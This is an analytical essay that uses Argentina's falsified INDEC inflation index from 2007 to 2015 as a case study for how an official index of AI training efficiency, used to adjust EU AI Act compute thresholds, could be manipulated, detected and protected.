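# What manipulated official statistics teach about an official index of AI efficiency

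## What an official AI efficiency index would measure and what would depend on it

Official statistics are numbers that a public body compiles and publishes, such as the inflation rate or the government deficit, and they are often used to set payments and legal duties. Pensions rise with a price index, some bonds pay out only when economic growth passes a set figure, and EU governments can face sanctions when their deficits exceed a limit. Officials have sometimes manipulated statistics in which they had a stake. Argentina's government falsified its inflation index from 2007, and Greek officials misreported the country's deficits before 2010. Some proposals for regulating artificial intelligence would create an official index of how efficiently developers can train AI models, and legal duties would change with it. Nobody has yet had the chance to manipulate such an index, so the older cases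 are the main evidence of how it might go wrong and what might protect it.

### Training compute and the thresholds built on it

To train a model, a developer runs data through it and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine what it does. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate this for one chip in *Training Compute Thresholds*. An NVIDIA A100 processor performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, so a week of continuous running comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Multiplying by the number of chips gives the total for the training run. At that speed, about 53,000 chips would need a week to reach 10^25 FLOP.

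A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law imposes duties on a model's developer. The best-known one in force is in the EU AI Act. Under its *Article 51*, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report models above 10^26 operations, but *Beyond Training* (2026) lists that order as revoked.

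Crossing the European threshold imposes significant costs on a developer. It must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against intrusion. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal information requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

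Heim and Koessler give mostly practical reasons for regulators to count the operations used to train a model, even though the worry is what the model can do. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can check the figure without learning trade secrets. Compute also correlates with capability. According to scaling laws, more compute reliably lowers error for a given design and training method. Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a crude proxy for risk, and they want it used only as a first filter to pick out the models that regulators should then examine properly.

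### Why a fixed threshold drifts, and the rule that would correct it

The compute needed to reach a given level of performance depends on a model's design and training method. Researchers keep finding better designs and methods, and each improvement reduces the compute needed. Algorithmic efficiency refers to this compute requirement, and algorithmic progress is the rate at which the requirement falls, expressed as a factor per year. At 3x a year, a developer can match this year's model next year with a third of the compute.

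A fixed compute threshold therefore corresponds to a different level of capability each year. Legislators who chose 10^26 FLOP had in mind roughly the models that could be trained with that much compute at the time. A few years later, a developer can build an equally capable model with far less compute, and that model falls below the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper that favours compute thresholds, acknowledges that improvements in architecture and training would soon make any fixed figure outdated.

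An official efficiency index would measure the drift. In the simplest design, the custodian (the body that compiles and publishes the index) fixes a level of performance on a chosen set of tests. It finds the least training compute anyone used to reach that level in the base year and the least anyone uses to reach it now, then divides the earlier figure by the later one. If developers needed 10^26 FLOP in the base year and 2 × 10^25 today, the index stands at 5. The design is much like that of a consumer price index, with tests in place of the basket of goods and training compute in place of prices.

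Heim and Koessler point out that lowering a threshold at the pace of efficiency improvements would keep it matched to one level of capability. Written as a rule:

$$T_t = \frac{T_0}{A_t}, \qquad A_t = a_1 \times a_2 \times \dots \times a_t$$

Here $T_0$ is the starting threshold, $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ are the algorithmic progress in each year, and $A_t$ is the cumulative progress up to year $t$. Suppose the starting threshold is 10^26 FLOP and true progress is 3x a year, but the custodian reports 2.5x. The 3x is a round figure for illustration, since researchers disagree about the real rate.

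| Year | Threshold at the true 3x (FLOP) | Threshold at the reported 2.5x (FLOP) | Published line too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | – |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.2x |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.4x |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^24 | 1.7x |

After three years, all models trained with between 3.7 × 10^24 and 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP are wrongly exempt. For example, with methods 27 times as efficient as at the start, a training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP is equivalent to about 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP in base-year terms. That is above the threshold the legislators set, but the developer has no obligations under the law.

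The false figure of 2.5x is a believable rate. Even if the custodian falsifies the figure in only one year and reports honestly afterward, the threshold stays 1.2 times too high until someone revises that year's figure.

An overstated figure of 3.5x would instead lower the threshold to about 2.3 × 10^24 after three years, and developers of models weaker than any the legislators meant to cover would have to comply.

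### What the law provides

The EU has no such rule in force. Instead, Article 51(3) of the Act says the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold in light of technological developments, "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", when this is necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. (A delegated act is secondary law that the Commission adopts itself, under a power granted in the main law.) Pinsent Masons reads this as a statutory duty to update, but the paragraph sets no deadline, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that it contains no automatic adjustment formula. The Commission decides when an update is necessary and how large it should be.

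The paragraph leaves unclear whether the threshold should go up or down. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower it. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, and Heim and Koessler take this to mean that the threshold should follow the frontier. When they wrote, the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, so following the frontier means raising the threshold. They also think the mention of hardware efficiency may rest on a misunderstanding, because cheaper computing lets more developers reach a given threshold but doesn't change how capable a model trained with that much compute will be.

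The Commission has been reviewing the figure slowly. In July 2025 the MLex reporter Luca Bertuzzi wrote that it would brief member states on its plans on 18 September, at a meeting of the AI Board, which brings them together (Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). That October the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's in-house science service, released six external studies on general-purpose models. One of them, by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes a framework for "dynamic threshold adjustment", with regular review periods and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. The Commission hasn't adopted this advice.

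In February 2026 the review was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to an internal note seen by MLex and reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to changing the threshold, and he expected tens of models to pass it within months. The EU's legislators then amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, describes as a response to difficulties in implementation. A copy of Article 51 from early September, after that package, still sets the threshold at 10^25.

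As of late November 2026, no delegated act changing the figure has come to light. The subject is also missing from published accounts of two meetings where it might have come up. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, doesn't mention it in a summary of the AI Board's 18 November session, and it isn't among the work areas in the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which covers a meeting of the Commission's independent experts five days later. Because short summaries leave things out, these omissions are weak evidence that the review has stalled, but decent evidence that no decision was imminent.

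No government appears to publish an official index of algorithmic efficiency, though an internal series at some ministry or agency could easily escape notice. The nearest thing in the EU is an idea under discussion with the companies that signed its code of practice for general-purpose models. According to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*, the Commission is considering industry-wide forecasts of technological trends, including algorithmic efficiency. If those forecasts were ever used to set a threshold, the firms bound by it would also be supplying the numbers.

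### Pressure in both directions

Heim and Koessler's account of why a threshold might move suggests that pressure on such an index could come from both sides, not only from those who want fewer duties. The case for lowering the threshold, as described above, is that dangerous capability gets cheaper as methods improve. One reason to raise it is that experience may show that models just over the threshold are fairly harmless, in which case regulators should concentrate on stronger ones. Society may also get better at coping with a given level of capability, for instance by using the same models for defence. Finally, falling costs bring start-ups and academic groups over a threshold meant for large companies, leaving them with compliance costs they can hardly afford and regulators with more files than they can review.

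Efficiency gains thus have opposing effects, since they make a model of fixed size more capable and also put it within reach of more developers. Heim and Koessler conclude that algorithmic progress sets only an upper limit on how fast a threshold may need to fall. They also distinguish fixed thresholds that regulators revise, like the European one, from dynamic ones that move by rule, and they sketch a dynamic rule tied to the largest training run. That rule and the indexing rule would both update the threshold automatically, but in opposite directions. Over three years, a threshold that kept pace with the largest run would rise 64-fold at the growth rate they cite, while one under the indexing rule at 3x a year would fall 27-fold.

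Most calls to update the EU figure have been to raise it. France and Germany pushed for a higher bar to ease the burden on local firms, Bertuzzi reported in 2025, while experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* records a recommendation to go to 10^26 with periodic review. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects to compute thresholds themselves because they may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. Under the indexing rule, three years of efficiency gains at 3x a year would lower the EU's figure from 10^25 to about 3.7 × 10^23, some 270 times below the recommended 10^26. An honest custodian of the index would therefore publish a number each year that supported lowering the threshold, when two of the Union's largest governments had asked to raise it.

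That is the pressure to understate progress, and companies just above the threshold would share it. There could also be pressure to overstate it. A government that wanted more oversight, or wanted to burden foreign developers, would welcome a high figure. So might a large company that already complies and wants its smaller competitors to bear the same costs. Heim and Koessler would let regulators override even a dynamic threshold. They don't mention it, but this would also help protect the index, because a minister who can openly set it aside has less reason to tamper with it.

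### Ways to distort an index

The cases from Argentina, Greece, China and the World Bank show six ways to manipulate a published number, which would take the following forms in an efficiency index.

- False inputs. The custodian's method is sound but somebody feeds it wrong data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the rules it compares all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, and an open letter that Uuk describes asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The lie can be cheap. In the third year of the example, a developer matches the reference performance with 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP but declares 6.4 × 10^24. The declared figure is still well under the previous year's line of 1.1 × 10^25, so the exaggeration triggers no duties, and if the custodian relies on that model the index comes out at 15.6 instead of 27.
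- A changed method. The custodian swaps the tests, the base year or the rule for choosing models, and the index moves although nothing in the world has. Replacing the reference year, basket or test set is called rebasing, and every index needs it from time to time, which makes it good cover.
- A withheld revision. The custodian knows that an old figure is wrong, or has a better series ready, and sits on it. The EU's unchanged 10^25 is a different matter, as far as anyone outside can tell: the Commission has put off a policy decision, and there is no sign of a finished number in a drawer.
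- Selective release. The custodian publishes the tests on which progress looks slow and drops the others, or holds the annual figure back until after a vote.
- Removal of staff. A minister replaces the people who would refuse to do any of the above. The method on paper can stay exactly as it was.
- Punishment of rivals. The government fines, prosecutes or cuts off data to whoever compiles a parallel index, meaning an independent measure of the same thing. This leaves the official number untouched and removes the means of checking it.

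None of these lines covers honest error, which would be common in this field. Heim and Koessler note that there is no standard method for measuring training compute. They would exclude the fine-tuning that follows the main training run, while a recital of the AI Act includes it. They also cite estimates that such later enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. So a custodian who tests finished products, enhancements included, could in good faith get a very different index from one who tests models as they come out of the main run, and the gap could easily be wider than the 1.7x in the worked example. Compute used while a model is answering raises the same difficulty, because if newer models are allowed to think for longer on the test, the gain shows up as training efficiency.

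The size of an error doesn't show whether anyone intended it. Its direction helps a little, since repeated errors that favour whoever controls the custodian deserve suspicion, but a flawed method can also err the same way every year by accident. The custodian's conduct is better evidence: whether it settled on the method before seeing the effect on the threshold, whether it published the change and the reason, and whether it corrected the mistake once someone pointed it out, even when the correction hurt. An outsider who has only the two rates, 2.5x from the custodian and 3x from a university group, can't tell a lie from a defensible estimate.

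## Argentina's inflation index, 2007 to 2015: how it was falsified and found out

In Argentina, outsiders had more evidence of manipulation than two conflicting inflation rates. INDEC, the national statistics institute, had published a consumer price index for years before the government interfered with it, so economists could compare the index's behavior before and after. Several statisticians whom the government pushed out also told the public what officials had asked them to do.

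The index covered greater Buenos Aires. INDEC staff recorded prices in a sample of shops and combined them into one monthly rate, which wage agreements and government bonds used. The law on statistical secrecy protected the shops' names. Inflation reached 12.3% in 2005. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, Guillermo Moreno, a senior trade official under President Néstor Kirchner, had the job of keeping the annual rate out of double digits.

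### Taking over the index

The pressure on INDEC began a year before the first false figure. Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia (2016), in *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics*, reconstruct the sequence, largely from newspaper articles. In February 2006 Moreno tried to get individual price records that the secrecy law protected. The government also asked INDEC which shops it surveyed, information that officials could use to press only those shops to hold prices down. The government asked staff to substitute products automatically, so that items with faster price rises would count for less, and to use prices from its price-control lists even when the surveyed shops didn't have the goods for sale. In October Moreno hired a market-research firm to produce an alternative index.

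According to Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the team that computed the index, Moreno wanted her to cut off the decimals of the monthly rate instead of rounding them (The Economist, *The price of cooking the books*, 2012). A monthly rate of 1.9% would become 1%, which lowers the compounded annual rate from 25.3% to 12.7%. Rounding errs upward about as often as downward, but cutting off decimals can never raise the rate. If every final digit is equally likely, it removes 0.45 points a month on average, which hides about 5.5 points of inflation over a year.

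In January 2007 INDEC's director announced that Beatriz Paglieri, Moreno's assistant, would spend a month at the institute checking the latest estimates. Bevacqua left on 29 January and Paglieri took over her post. Knowledge at Wharton reports that Kirchner ordered the replacement because Bevacqua had refused to supply information about the surveyed shops. According to *Argentine Peso Yields Surge on Inflation Manipulation Concern*, a February 2007 news story, the newspaper Clarín reported that she had declined to change the method. Ana María Edwin, who later ran INDEC, told The Economist that the old team had artificially raised the index, perhaps to benefit holders of inflation-linked bonds. Her evidence was that before 2007 the calculations hadn't reflected Moreno's agreements with retailers to cap the prices of basic goods. The Economist concluded instead that INDEC had apparently begun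 to use some government-mandated prices in place of the ones shoppers paid.

INDEC published the January inflation rate, 1.1%, three hours late and without explanation. The central bank (BCRA) noted in its monthly bulletin that the forecasters it surveyed had expected 1.3%, and Knowledge at Wharton mentions estimates above 1.5%. La Nación's *Acusan al Gobierno de manipular datos del Indec* reported accusations that the government had changed how INDEC measured health and tourism costs to get the number it wanted.

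January's gap of 0.2 to 0.4 points was about the size of an ordinary forecasting miss, so that month alone was weak evidence. The later figures were harder to explain. According to Cavallo and colleagues, the monthly rate fell to 0.4% in February and kept falling in the following months. The official rate for 2007 was 8.5%, while a group of displaced INDEC experts estimated inflation at 22%, according to MercoPress' *Argentina's statistics reliability again on the spotlight* (2008).

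Over the next year or so, the government made the index harder to check. INDEC stopped publishing several of the detailed series behind the headline rate and announced "methodological changes" that it never disclosed. In September 2007 it altered the inflation rate of Mendoza province before publication and changed the calculation of a separate national index, which it dropped in May 2008. INDEC's director had resigned in March 2007, and in July the government fired the head of the national household survey. In January 2008 it cut the wages of INDEC staff. Cavallo and colleagues also report that government supporters physically assaulted some employees in the finance ministry's building in May 2008.

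The Economist reported in 2012 that INDEC removed a product from the basket when its price spiked. Edwin defended the practice by saying that poor people stop buying things that have become expensive: "I will leave those tomatoes for the rich." She was partly right, because a proper consumer price index does have rules for changes in what people buy. A statistician can defend such a rule if she fixes it in advance and publishes it, but INDEC did neither for its undisclosed changes. If a basket has ten equally weighted products, and nine go up by 10% and one by 110%, average inflation is 20%. Without the tenth product, it is 10%. If staff remove products when prices jump but not when they fall, the index will run low every year.

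### Who gained

Bevacqua thinks the main motive was the 2007 presidential election, in which Cristina Fernández de Kirchner ran to succeed her husband as voters were becoming worried about inflation. In GlobalMarkets' 2011 magazine report *Argentina*, she says the manipulation then "just got out of their hands". She also says an official justified the interference to her as a way to short-change international holders of inflation-linked bonds.

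Understating inflation could save the state a lot of money. About 40% of Argentina's debt was linked to inflation in early 2007, according to *Argentine Peso Yields Surge on Inflation Manipulation Concern*. What the state owes on an inflation-linked bond rises with the price index, so an index that runs low reduces the debt directly. The Economist gives two figures for the rise in prices between the beginning of 2007 and early 2012, 44% from INDEC and 137% from a private firm. On those figures, the state would owe 144 pesos on a linked debt that started at 100 pesos, when it should owe 237, and the creditor would lose 39%.

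Among these sources, only Miguel Kiguel, a former finance secretary, estimates the total saving. He told GlobalMarkets that the interference had cut Argentina's debt by $22 billion and saved $800 million in interest. These are one economist's round numbers, and they don't subtract the losses of Argentines who held the debt. As Kiguel noted, the state-run pension system held most of the debt by then, so most of the loss fell on Argentines. Cavallo and colleagues agree that the government's own pension funds held most of the inflation-linked bonds.

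New borrowing became more expensive. When Bevacqua left, two investment banks told clients to demand higher yields on Argentine bonds, according to MercoPress' *Credibility blow to Kirchner's price controls policy* (2007). Kirchner replied that the country's risk premium had risen from 184 points to 202 and that "this does not happen because of the removal of an official". In 2008 the government paid 15% on new debt it sold to Venezuela. The economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati, in a press digest from Spain's Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social, says that investors gave Argentina the same risk premium as Brazil in January 2007 and later the same as Venezuela, because they saw the false index as a disguised default. He and Cavallo and colleagues also blame the index for capital leaving the country. The global financial crisis struck in the same years, so although the false index fairly clearly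 contributed to these losses, it is unclear how much of them it caused.

Creditors who went to court in Argentina did badly. Even after a new government took office in December 2015, a federal appeals court backed INDEC's figures from the disputed years against a holder of inflation-linked bonds, according to El Cronista's *Tras fallo judicial a su favor, Moreno desafía a quienes descreían*, and Moreno presented the decision as vindication. Economists almost all thought the index was false by then, and the state could still settle its debts with it. (A low price index also inflates measured economic growth, and Argentina had sold securities that paid out on growth. That belongs to a later section.)

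### Measuring the gap from outside

Dante Sica, who ran a consultancy in Buenos Aires, told GlobalMarkets that before 2007 nobody had paid a consultancy for an inflation estimate, because everyone trusted the official one. The parallel indices therefore had to start from scratch, mostly after the falsification had begun.

Alberto Cavallo, an MIT economist, built a price index from supermarket websites. Software recorded the price of every product a retailer listed online each day, and the index tracked the changes. INDEC, Argentina's national statistics agency, had no control over the process. In March 2008, Cavallo and his colleagues began publishing the results on a website called Inflación Verdadera ("true inflation"). Their inflation rate was about three times the official one.

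Online supermarket prices leave out rent, school fees and most services, so they might rise faster than prices overall. Cavallo had no long run of online prices from INDEC's honest years to check this, so his 2013 article in the Journal of Monetary Economics compares Argentina with four other Latin American countries. He collected prices from the largest supermarket in each country between October 2007 and March 2011 and treated them all the same way. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, the online index came close to official inflation. In Argentina, it rose at nearly three times the official rate. A flaw in the method should have produced a similar gap in the other four countries.

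PriceStats, a private company connected with Cavallo's research project at MIT, later produced the series that The Economist adopted. In February 2012 the magazine compared that series with the official index.

| | PriceStats | INDEC |
|---|---|---|
| Annual inflation, early 2012 | 24.4% | 9.7% |
| Rise in prices since the beginning of 2007 | 137% | 44% |

By the date in the second row, prices were 1.65 times as high as INDEC's index implied. That is close to the 1.7x error in the previous section's worked example, though it took about five years to build up instead of three.

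Cavallo has a stake in the rival index, and Cavallo and colleagues disclose in the working-paper version of their 2016 study that at least one of them has a potentially relevant financial relationship. So it matters that people using other methods got similar results. Bevacqua ran an index for a think tank using INDEC's old procedure. Nine provinces had their own price indices, and provincial governments not aligned with the president kept publishing them despite federal pressure. Economists combined these into one series, weighting them to follow the official index as closely as possible before 2007. The combined series diverged from the official index in the month of the takeover. Víctor Beker, a former INDEC director, calculated that the provincial indices rose by 201% on average between January 2007 and November 2012, compared with 65% for INDEC's.

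According to Cavallo and colleagues, the unofficial inflation rates averaged about 10 percentage points a year above the official one. The unofficial indices weren't fully independent. Bevacqua's used Mendoza's provincial figures for 2007 and data from a private firm, possibly PriceStats itself. The provincial series is better evidence, because other public offices collected the prices and its figures had agreed with INDEC's before anyone had a motive to falsify them.

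INDEC's own publications also contained evidence of the falsification. In 2009 President Fernández de Kirchner set up a commission of five public universities to examine the institute. GlobalMarkets reports that four withheld their findings for fear of losing state funding, while the University of Buenos Aires put its report online. Its economists regressed the national index on the price indices of three provinces. The R², the share of the variation in the national index that the provincial indices accounted for, was 0.67 up to late 2006 and 0.35 from December 2006 to February 2010. They also found that between March 2007 and April 2010 INDEC's wage index rose by 80% and its price index by 28%. If both were right, real wages had grown by about 40% in three years, which workers' productivity did not explain. The economists concluded that the discrepancies went far beyond any debate over method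 and that the problem was institutional.

It is hard to falsify one official series without contradicting the others. INDEC put the GDP deflator, the price measure that statisticians use to strip inflation out of economic growth, near 20% in late 2012, when its consumer index showed about 10%. Cavallo and colleagues explain that a 10% deflator would have implied real growth above 15%, which nobody would have believed. Other parts of the state didn't trust the consumer index. The education ministry agreed to a 30% raise for teachers in February 2011, and Bevacqua said that the labour ministry used her figures.

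Some researchers look for manipulation in the digits themselves. Benford's law describes how often each digit comes first in many kinds of naturally occurring data:

$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

Under Benford's law, the first digit of a number is 1 about 30% of the time and 9 less than 5% of the time. People who invent numbers tend to spread the digits more evenly, so auditors treat a bad fit as a reason to look closer. Miranda-Zanetti, Delbianco and Tohmé used the law in a 2019 article to argue that someone had tampered with Argentina's inflation data.

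Benford's law is a weak test of an inflation series. It works best for data that span several orders of magnitude, such as city populations or company accounts, while monthly inflation rates with one decimal mostly fall in a narrow range. Honest figures can therefore fit the law badly. A country with steady inflation of around 2% a month will publish many rates that begin with 1 or 2, and a real change in the level of inflation shifts the digits just as tampering would.

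The test can also miss a real fraud. Data that fit Benford's law still fit it after being multiplied by a constant such as 0.4. The Economist noticed that INDEC's rate and PriceStats' sped up and slowed down together, which suggests that INDEC was still tracking real prices and reducing the result. The test is poor at detecting that kind of fraud. It would be useless on a published AI efficiency index, because an annual factor between 2 and 4 nearly always starts with a 2 or a 3. But the compute figures that developers report span many orders of magnitude, so an auditor could at least try the test on those.

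Cavallo's approach would be harder than the digit test to apply to AI. His rival index worked because supermarket prices were public, whereas most figures for training compute come from the developers themselves.

### What households made of the false figure

The long falsification gave economists a natural experiment, a real event they could study much like a designed experiment. Since August 2006, Torcuato Di Tella University in Buenos Aires had surveyed households monthly about the inflation they expected over the next year. Cavallo and colleagues compared the median answer with the official rate and with PriceStats. Soon after the takeover, expectations moved away from the official rate and lined up with the unofficial ones. Cavallo and colleagues concede that this can't show what households would have expected if INDEC had stayed honest, or whether households were ignoring the official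 rate or adjusting it.

To find out, they ran an experiment with 3,138 respondents as part of an online opinion poll in December 2012. A control group of 750 got no information. Each of the others read one sentence saying that, according to either an official or an unofficial indicator, inflation over the past year had been about 10%, 20% or 30%. All three figures came from real indicators. INDEC's consumer index showed about 10%, its GDP deflator about 20% and its wage series about 30%. Unofficial sources covered the same range, including a think tank close to the government that put inflation near 10%. Respondents then gave their own estimates of past inflation. The average estimates were as follows.

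| Figure in the message | From an official source | From an unofficial source |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.6% | 26.4% |
| 20% | 33.6% | 28.9% |
| 30% | 42.1% | 34.8% |

The control group's average estimate was 28.3%. People who read that official inflation was 10% gave almost the same answers as people who read that unofficial inflation was 20%, and "official 20%" had about the same effect as "unofficial 30%". The researchers found no statistically significant difference within either pair. Respondents were apparently adding about 10 points to any official number, which matched the actual gap between official and unofficial inflation. They still used the official figures, since a higher one led to higher estimates.

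This result probably overstates somewhat how well the public corrected for the false figures. In the sample, 61% had a college degree, against 16% of Argentine adults, and only 24% said they had voted for Fernández de Kirchner in 2011, compared with 54% nationally. Cavallo and colleagues say that reweighting the answers to match the population gives similar results. They also warn that part of the effect may come from people repeating a number they have just read. In their earlier work, only about half of the reaction to messages like these was genuine learning. The correction also depended on the bias being stable and well publicised. After almost six years of newspaper stories about rival indices, respondents could know roughly how much to add, which nobody could have known in the first months of 2007.

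A false index may also make people slow to believe good news. Raising the unofficial figure in the message from 20% to 30% moved estimates up by 5.9 points, while lowering it from 20% to 10% moved them down by only 2.5. Similarly, outside the experiment, unofficial inflation fell by 13 points between September 2008 and July 2009, but households' expectations fell by only 7. Cavallo and colleagues suspect that after years of false low figures people distrusted any low figure, even from an independent source. They have no data from before the manipulation to test this, and the difference between the two effects in the experiment is only marginally significant (p = 0.07). If they are right, an honest custodian who takes over later will struggle to persuade people that inflation has fallen.

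In February 2013 the government tried to change the prices themselves by freezing those of hundreds of products. It chose goods with a large weight in the index and concentrated on big brands and supermarket chains. Measured inflation fell, but inflation expectations did not. Cavallo and colleagues found that shoppers outside a large supermarket chain hadn't noticed that prices were rising more slowly for controlled products than for others. An AI developer could similarly influence an efficiency index by tuning its models to the index's tests, without making any figure in it false.

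Recognizing that the official inflation rate was too low did not help people whose income depended on it. A saver could assume that inflation was 10 points above INDEC's rate, but her inflation-linked bond still paid by that rate. Unions had more flexibility and used independent estimates when they negotiated pay. A compute threshold would work more like the bond, because the published threshold would apply even if every specialist knew it was wrong.

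### Fines, threats and a trial

In February 2011, Moreno sent letters to more than half a dozen consultancies whose private estimates had become embarrassing, giving them 48 hours to explain their methods. The government accused them of selling false information about prices, under a fair-trading law against misleading advertising. INDEC, whose own figures were in dispute, reviewed the answers. One consultancy explained its method and was fined about 500,000 pesos for getting it wrong, according to GlobalMarkets, and Bevacqua received a similar fine. Cavallo and colleagues describe the fines as penalties for refusing to answer. Firms seem to have been fined in both cases, since GlobalMarkets also says that they faced fines whether or not they replied. The Economist quotes one objection, that an economist shouldn't have included domestic service in his index because its cost was "a wage, not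 a price".

The threat worked on some firms. On 17 March Economía & Regiones announced that it would stop publishing its inflation figures, citing "unjust persecution". Opposition members of Congress were immune from prosecution, so from May 2011 they published a monthly average of the private estimates under their own names. Readers no longer knew which firm had produced which number, but the average was still a check on INDEC, and the press cited it widely.

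A judge rejected the fines that same month, and an Argentine appeals court overturned them, according to MercoPress. In September the government wrote to the consultants again, this time threatening criminal prosecution if they kept publishing. The American Statistical Association protested and urged the United Nations to act. In February 2012 The Economist replaced INDEC's inflation figures with figures from PriceStats. The IMF censured Argentina a year later, and the falsification continued until the change of government in December 2015.

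The criminal case against the officials took much longer, from a complaint in February 2007 to a federal court's verdict in Buenos Aires on 7 August 2024. The court convicted Moreno and Paglieri of abuse of authority together with the destruction of public records, gave each a three-year suspended sentence and barred them from public office for six years, according to Infobae's *Casación ordenó revisar la prescripción de Guillermo Moreno* (2026). It acquitted two INDEC employees. Prosecutors had asked for four years in prison and a ten-year ban, according to Buenos Aires Times' *INDEC case*.

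The prosecutors had also accused the officials of revealing secret data and of putting false statements into the official inflation releases from January 2007 on. *Alegato Causa N° 5197/2007 Manipulación de datos en el INDEC* (Luciani and Ipohorski Lenkiewicz, 2024) lists these counts separately from abuse of authority. The court convicted on neither. Moreno later said in a television interview that the court had found him innocent of manipulating data, as La Nación reported in *Tenso cruce entre Guillermo Moreno y Romina Manguel*. No court has convicted him of publishing a false rate. But according to La Voz's *La Justicia confirmó la condena contra Guillermo Moreno por manipular datos*, the judges found that from Easter 2006 to January 2007 he had pressed INDEC officials to give him confidential data and to change how they calculated the index. The evidence that the published rates were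 false comes from economists' measurements and the testimony of former staff.

Even the convictions may be overturned. An appeals court upheld them in May 2025, but on 1 July 2026 it ordered the trial court to reconsider whether the time limit for prosecution had run out. The limit for these offences is four years, and more than five had passed between the summons to trial in May 2019 and the verdict. The trial court had held that the time limit was suspended because one of the accused still worked at INDEC under contract. By two votes to one, the appeals judges ruled that this only counts if the person's post gives them influence over the investigation, and nobody had established what her job was. In September they rejected the prosecutor's attempt to take the question to the Supreme Court, according to La Nación's *Mandan a un tribunal oral a revisar si corresponde anular la condena*. He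 then appealed to the Supreme Court directly, according to Infobae's *Caso INDEC* (2026). No ruling has come to light since, and the convictions stand while the trial court decides whether it was too late to convict anyone.

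## How Argentina's inflation index recovered, and the 2026 dispute over updating it

While the criminal complaint was in the courts, the main outside pressure to repair the index came from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which requires its members to give it accurate economic data. In July 2011 the IMF found that Argentina's inflation and GDP figures breached this requirement. Its executive board issued a statement of concern in September 2012 and a declaration of censure on 1 February 2013. The IMF (2013) gave Argentina until 29 September to bring both sets of figures into line with international guidelines.

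The measure was unprecedented, according to Bangkok Post's *Argentina to launch new inflation data method*, and could lead to Argentina losing its vote or even its membership. Hernán Lorenzino, the economy minister, complained of a "double standard" and said that a new method would start in the last quarter of the year, but it didn't. The board could have imposed tougher sanctions after the missed deadline, but in December it set a new timetable. Under this second IMF (2013) decision, Argentina had to publish a national price index and revised GDP estimates by the end of March 2014 and complete further steps by February 2015.

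### The index of 2014

The old index's last official annual inflation rate was 10.9%, for 2013. Its replacement covered more of the country and took its weights from a 2012–13 household spending survey, according to CREEBBA, a research centre in Bahía Blanca. The new index's first monthly rate was 3.7%, for January 2014.

The new index was much more accurate than the old one. Opposition members of Congress, who were still publishing their average of private estimates, put January inflation at 4.61%, according to El Cronista's *El Gobierno admitió una inflación más alta*. The new official rate was about 80% of that. For December, the old index had shown 1.4%, well under half of the private average.

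But Ana María Edwin, who had defended removing tomatoes from the basket, still ran INDEC. She presented the new index as the work of provincial offices and 17 universities. That spring, El Cronista's *Inflación* pointed out that nobody in the government had explained how inflation had gone from 1.4% to 3.7% in a month. INDEC also withheld the regional figures, and former INDEC technicians suspected that officials wanted to avoid a comparison with private data for the same area. Economists could have made that comparison in an afternoon, so withholding the data considerably damaged the index's credibility.

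In June 2014 the IMF's board recognised that Argentina had carried out the first set of actions on its list, and in December that it had carried out the second. Neither decision was a finding that Argentina's inflation rate was right. At the end of the year the opposition was still publishing its own average, which came to 38.5% for 2014. In June 2015 the IMF (2015) acknowledged "material progress" but found some of the last actions incomplete, and it gave Argentina another year.

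### Starting again in 2016

Mauricio Macri became president on 10 December 2015. He put the economist Jorge Todesca in charge of INDEC, and Graciela Bevacqua, whom the government had pushed out in January 2007, returned as technical director. They found the price collectors and their immediate supervisors still at work. The rest of the price department was "decimated", Bevacqua said in El Cronista's *El INDEC suspende difusión de datos hasta tener revisión de recursos humanos*. Of INDEC's 1,642 employees, 468 had permanent posts, and Todesca said the agency had held no open competition for jobs since 1994.

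INDEC stopped publishing figures on prices, GDP, poverty and unemployment, then extended the suspension to all its indices while it reviewed its staff. On 7 January 2016 Macri declared a state of emergency in the statistical system until the end of the year. *Decreto 55/2016* (Boletín Oficial, the government gazette, 2016) let the finance minister appoint INDEC's directors for 180 working days outside the normal rules, if the head of INDEC proposed them. The minister could also give the head of INDEC the power to remove existing directors. Macri's government thus repaired the institute with much the same power to replace staff quickly that its predecessor had used to wreck it.

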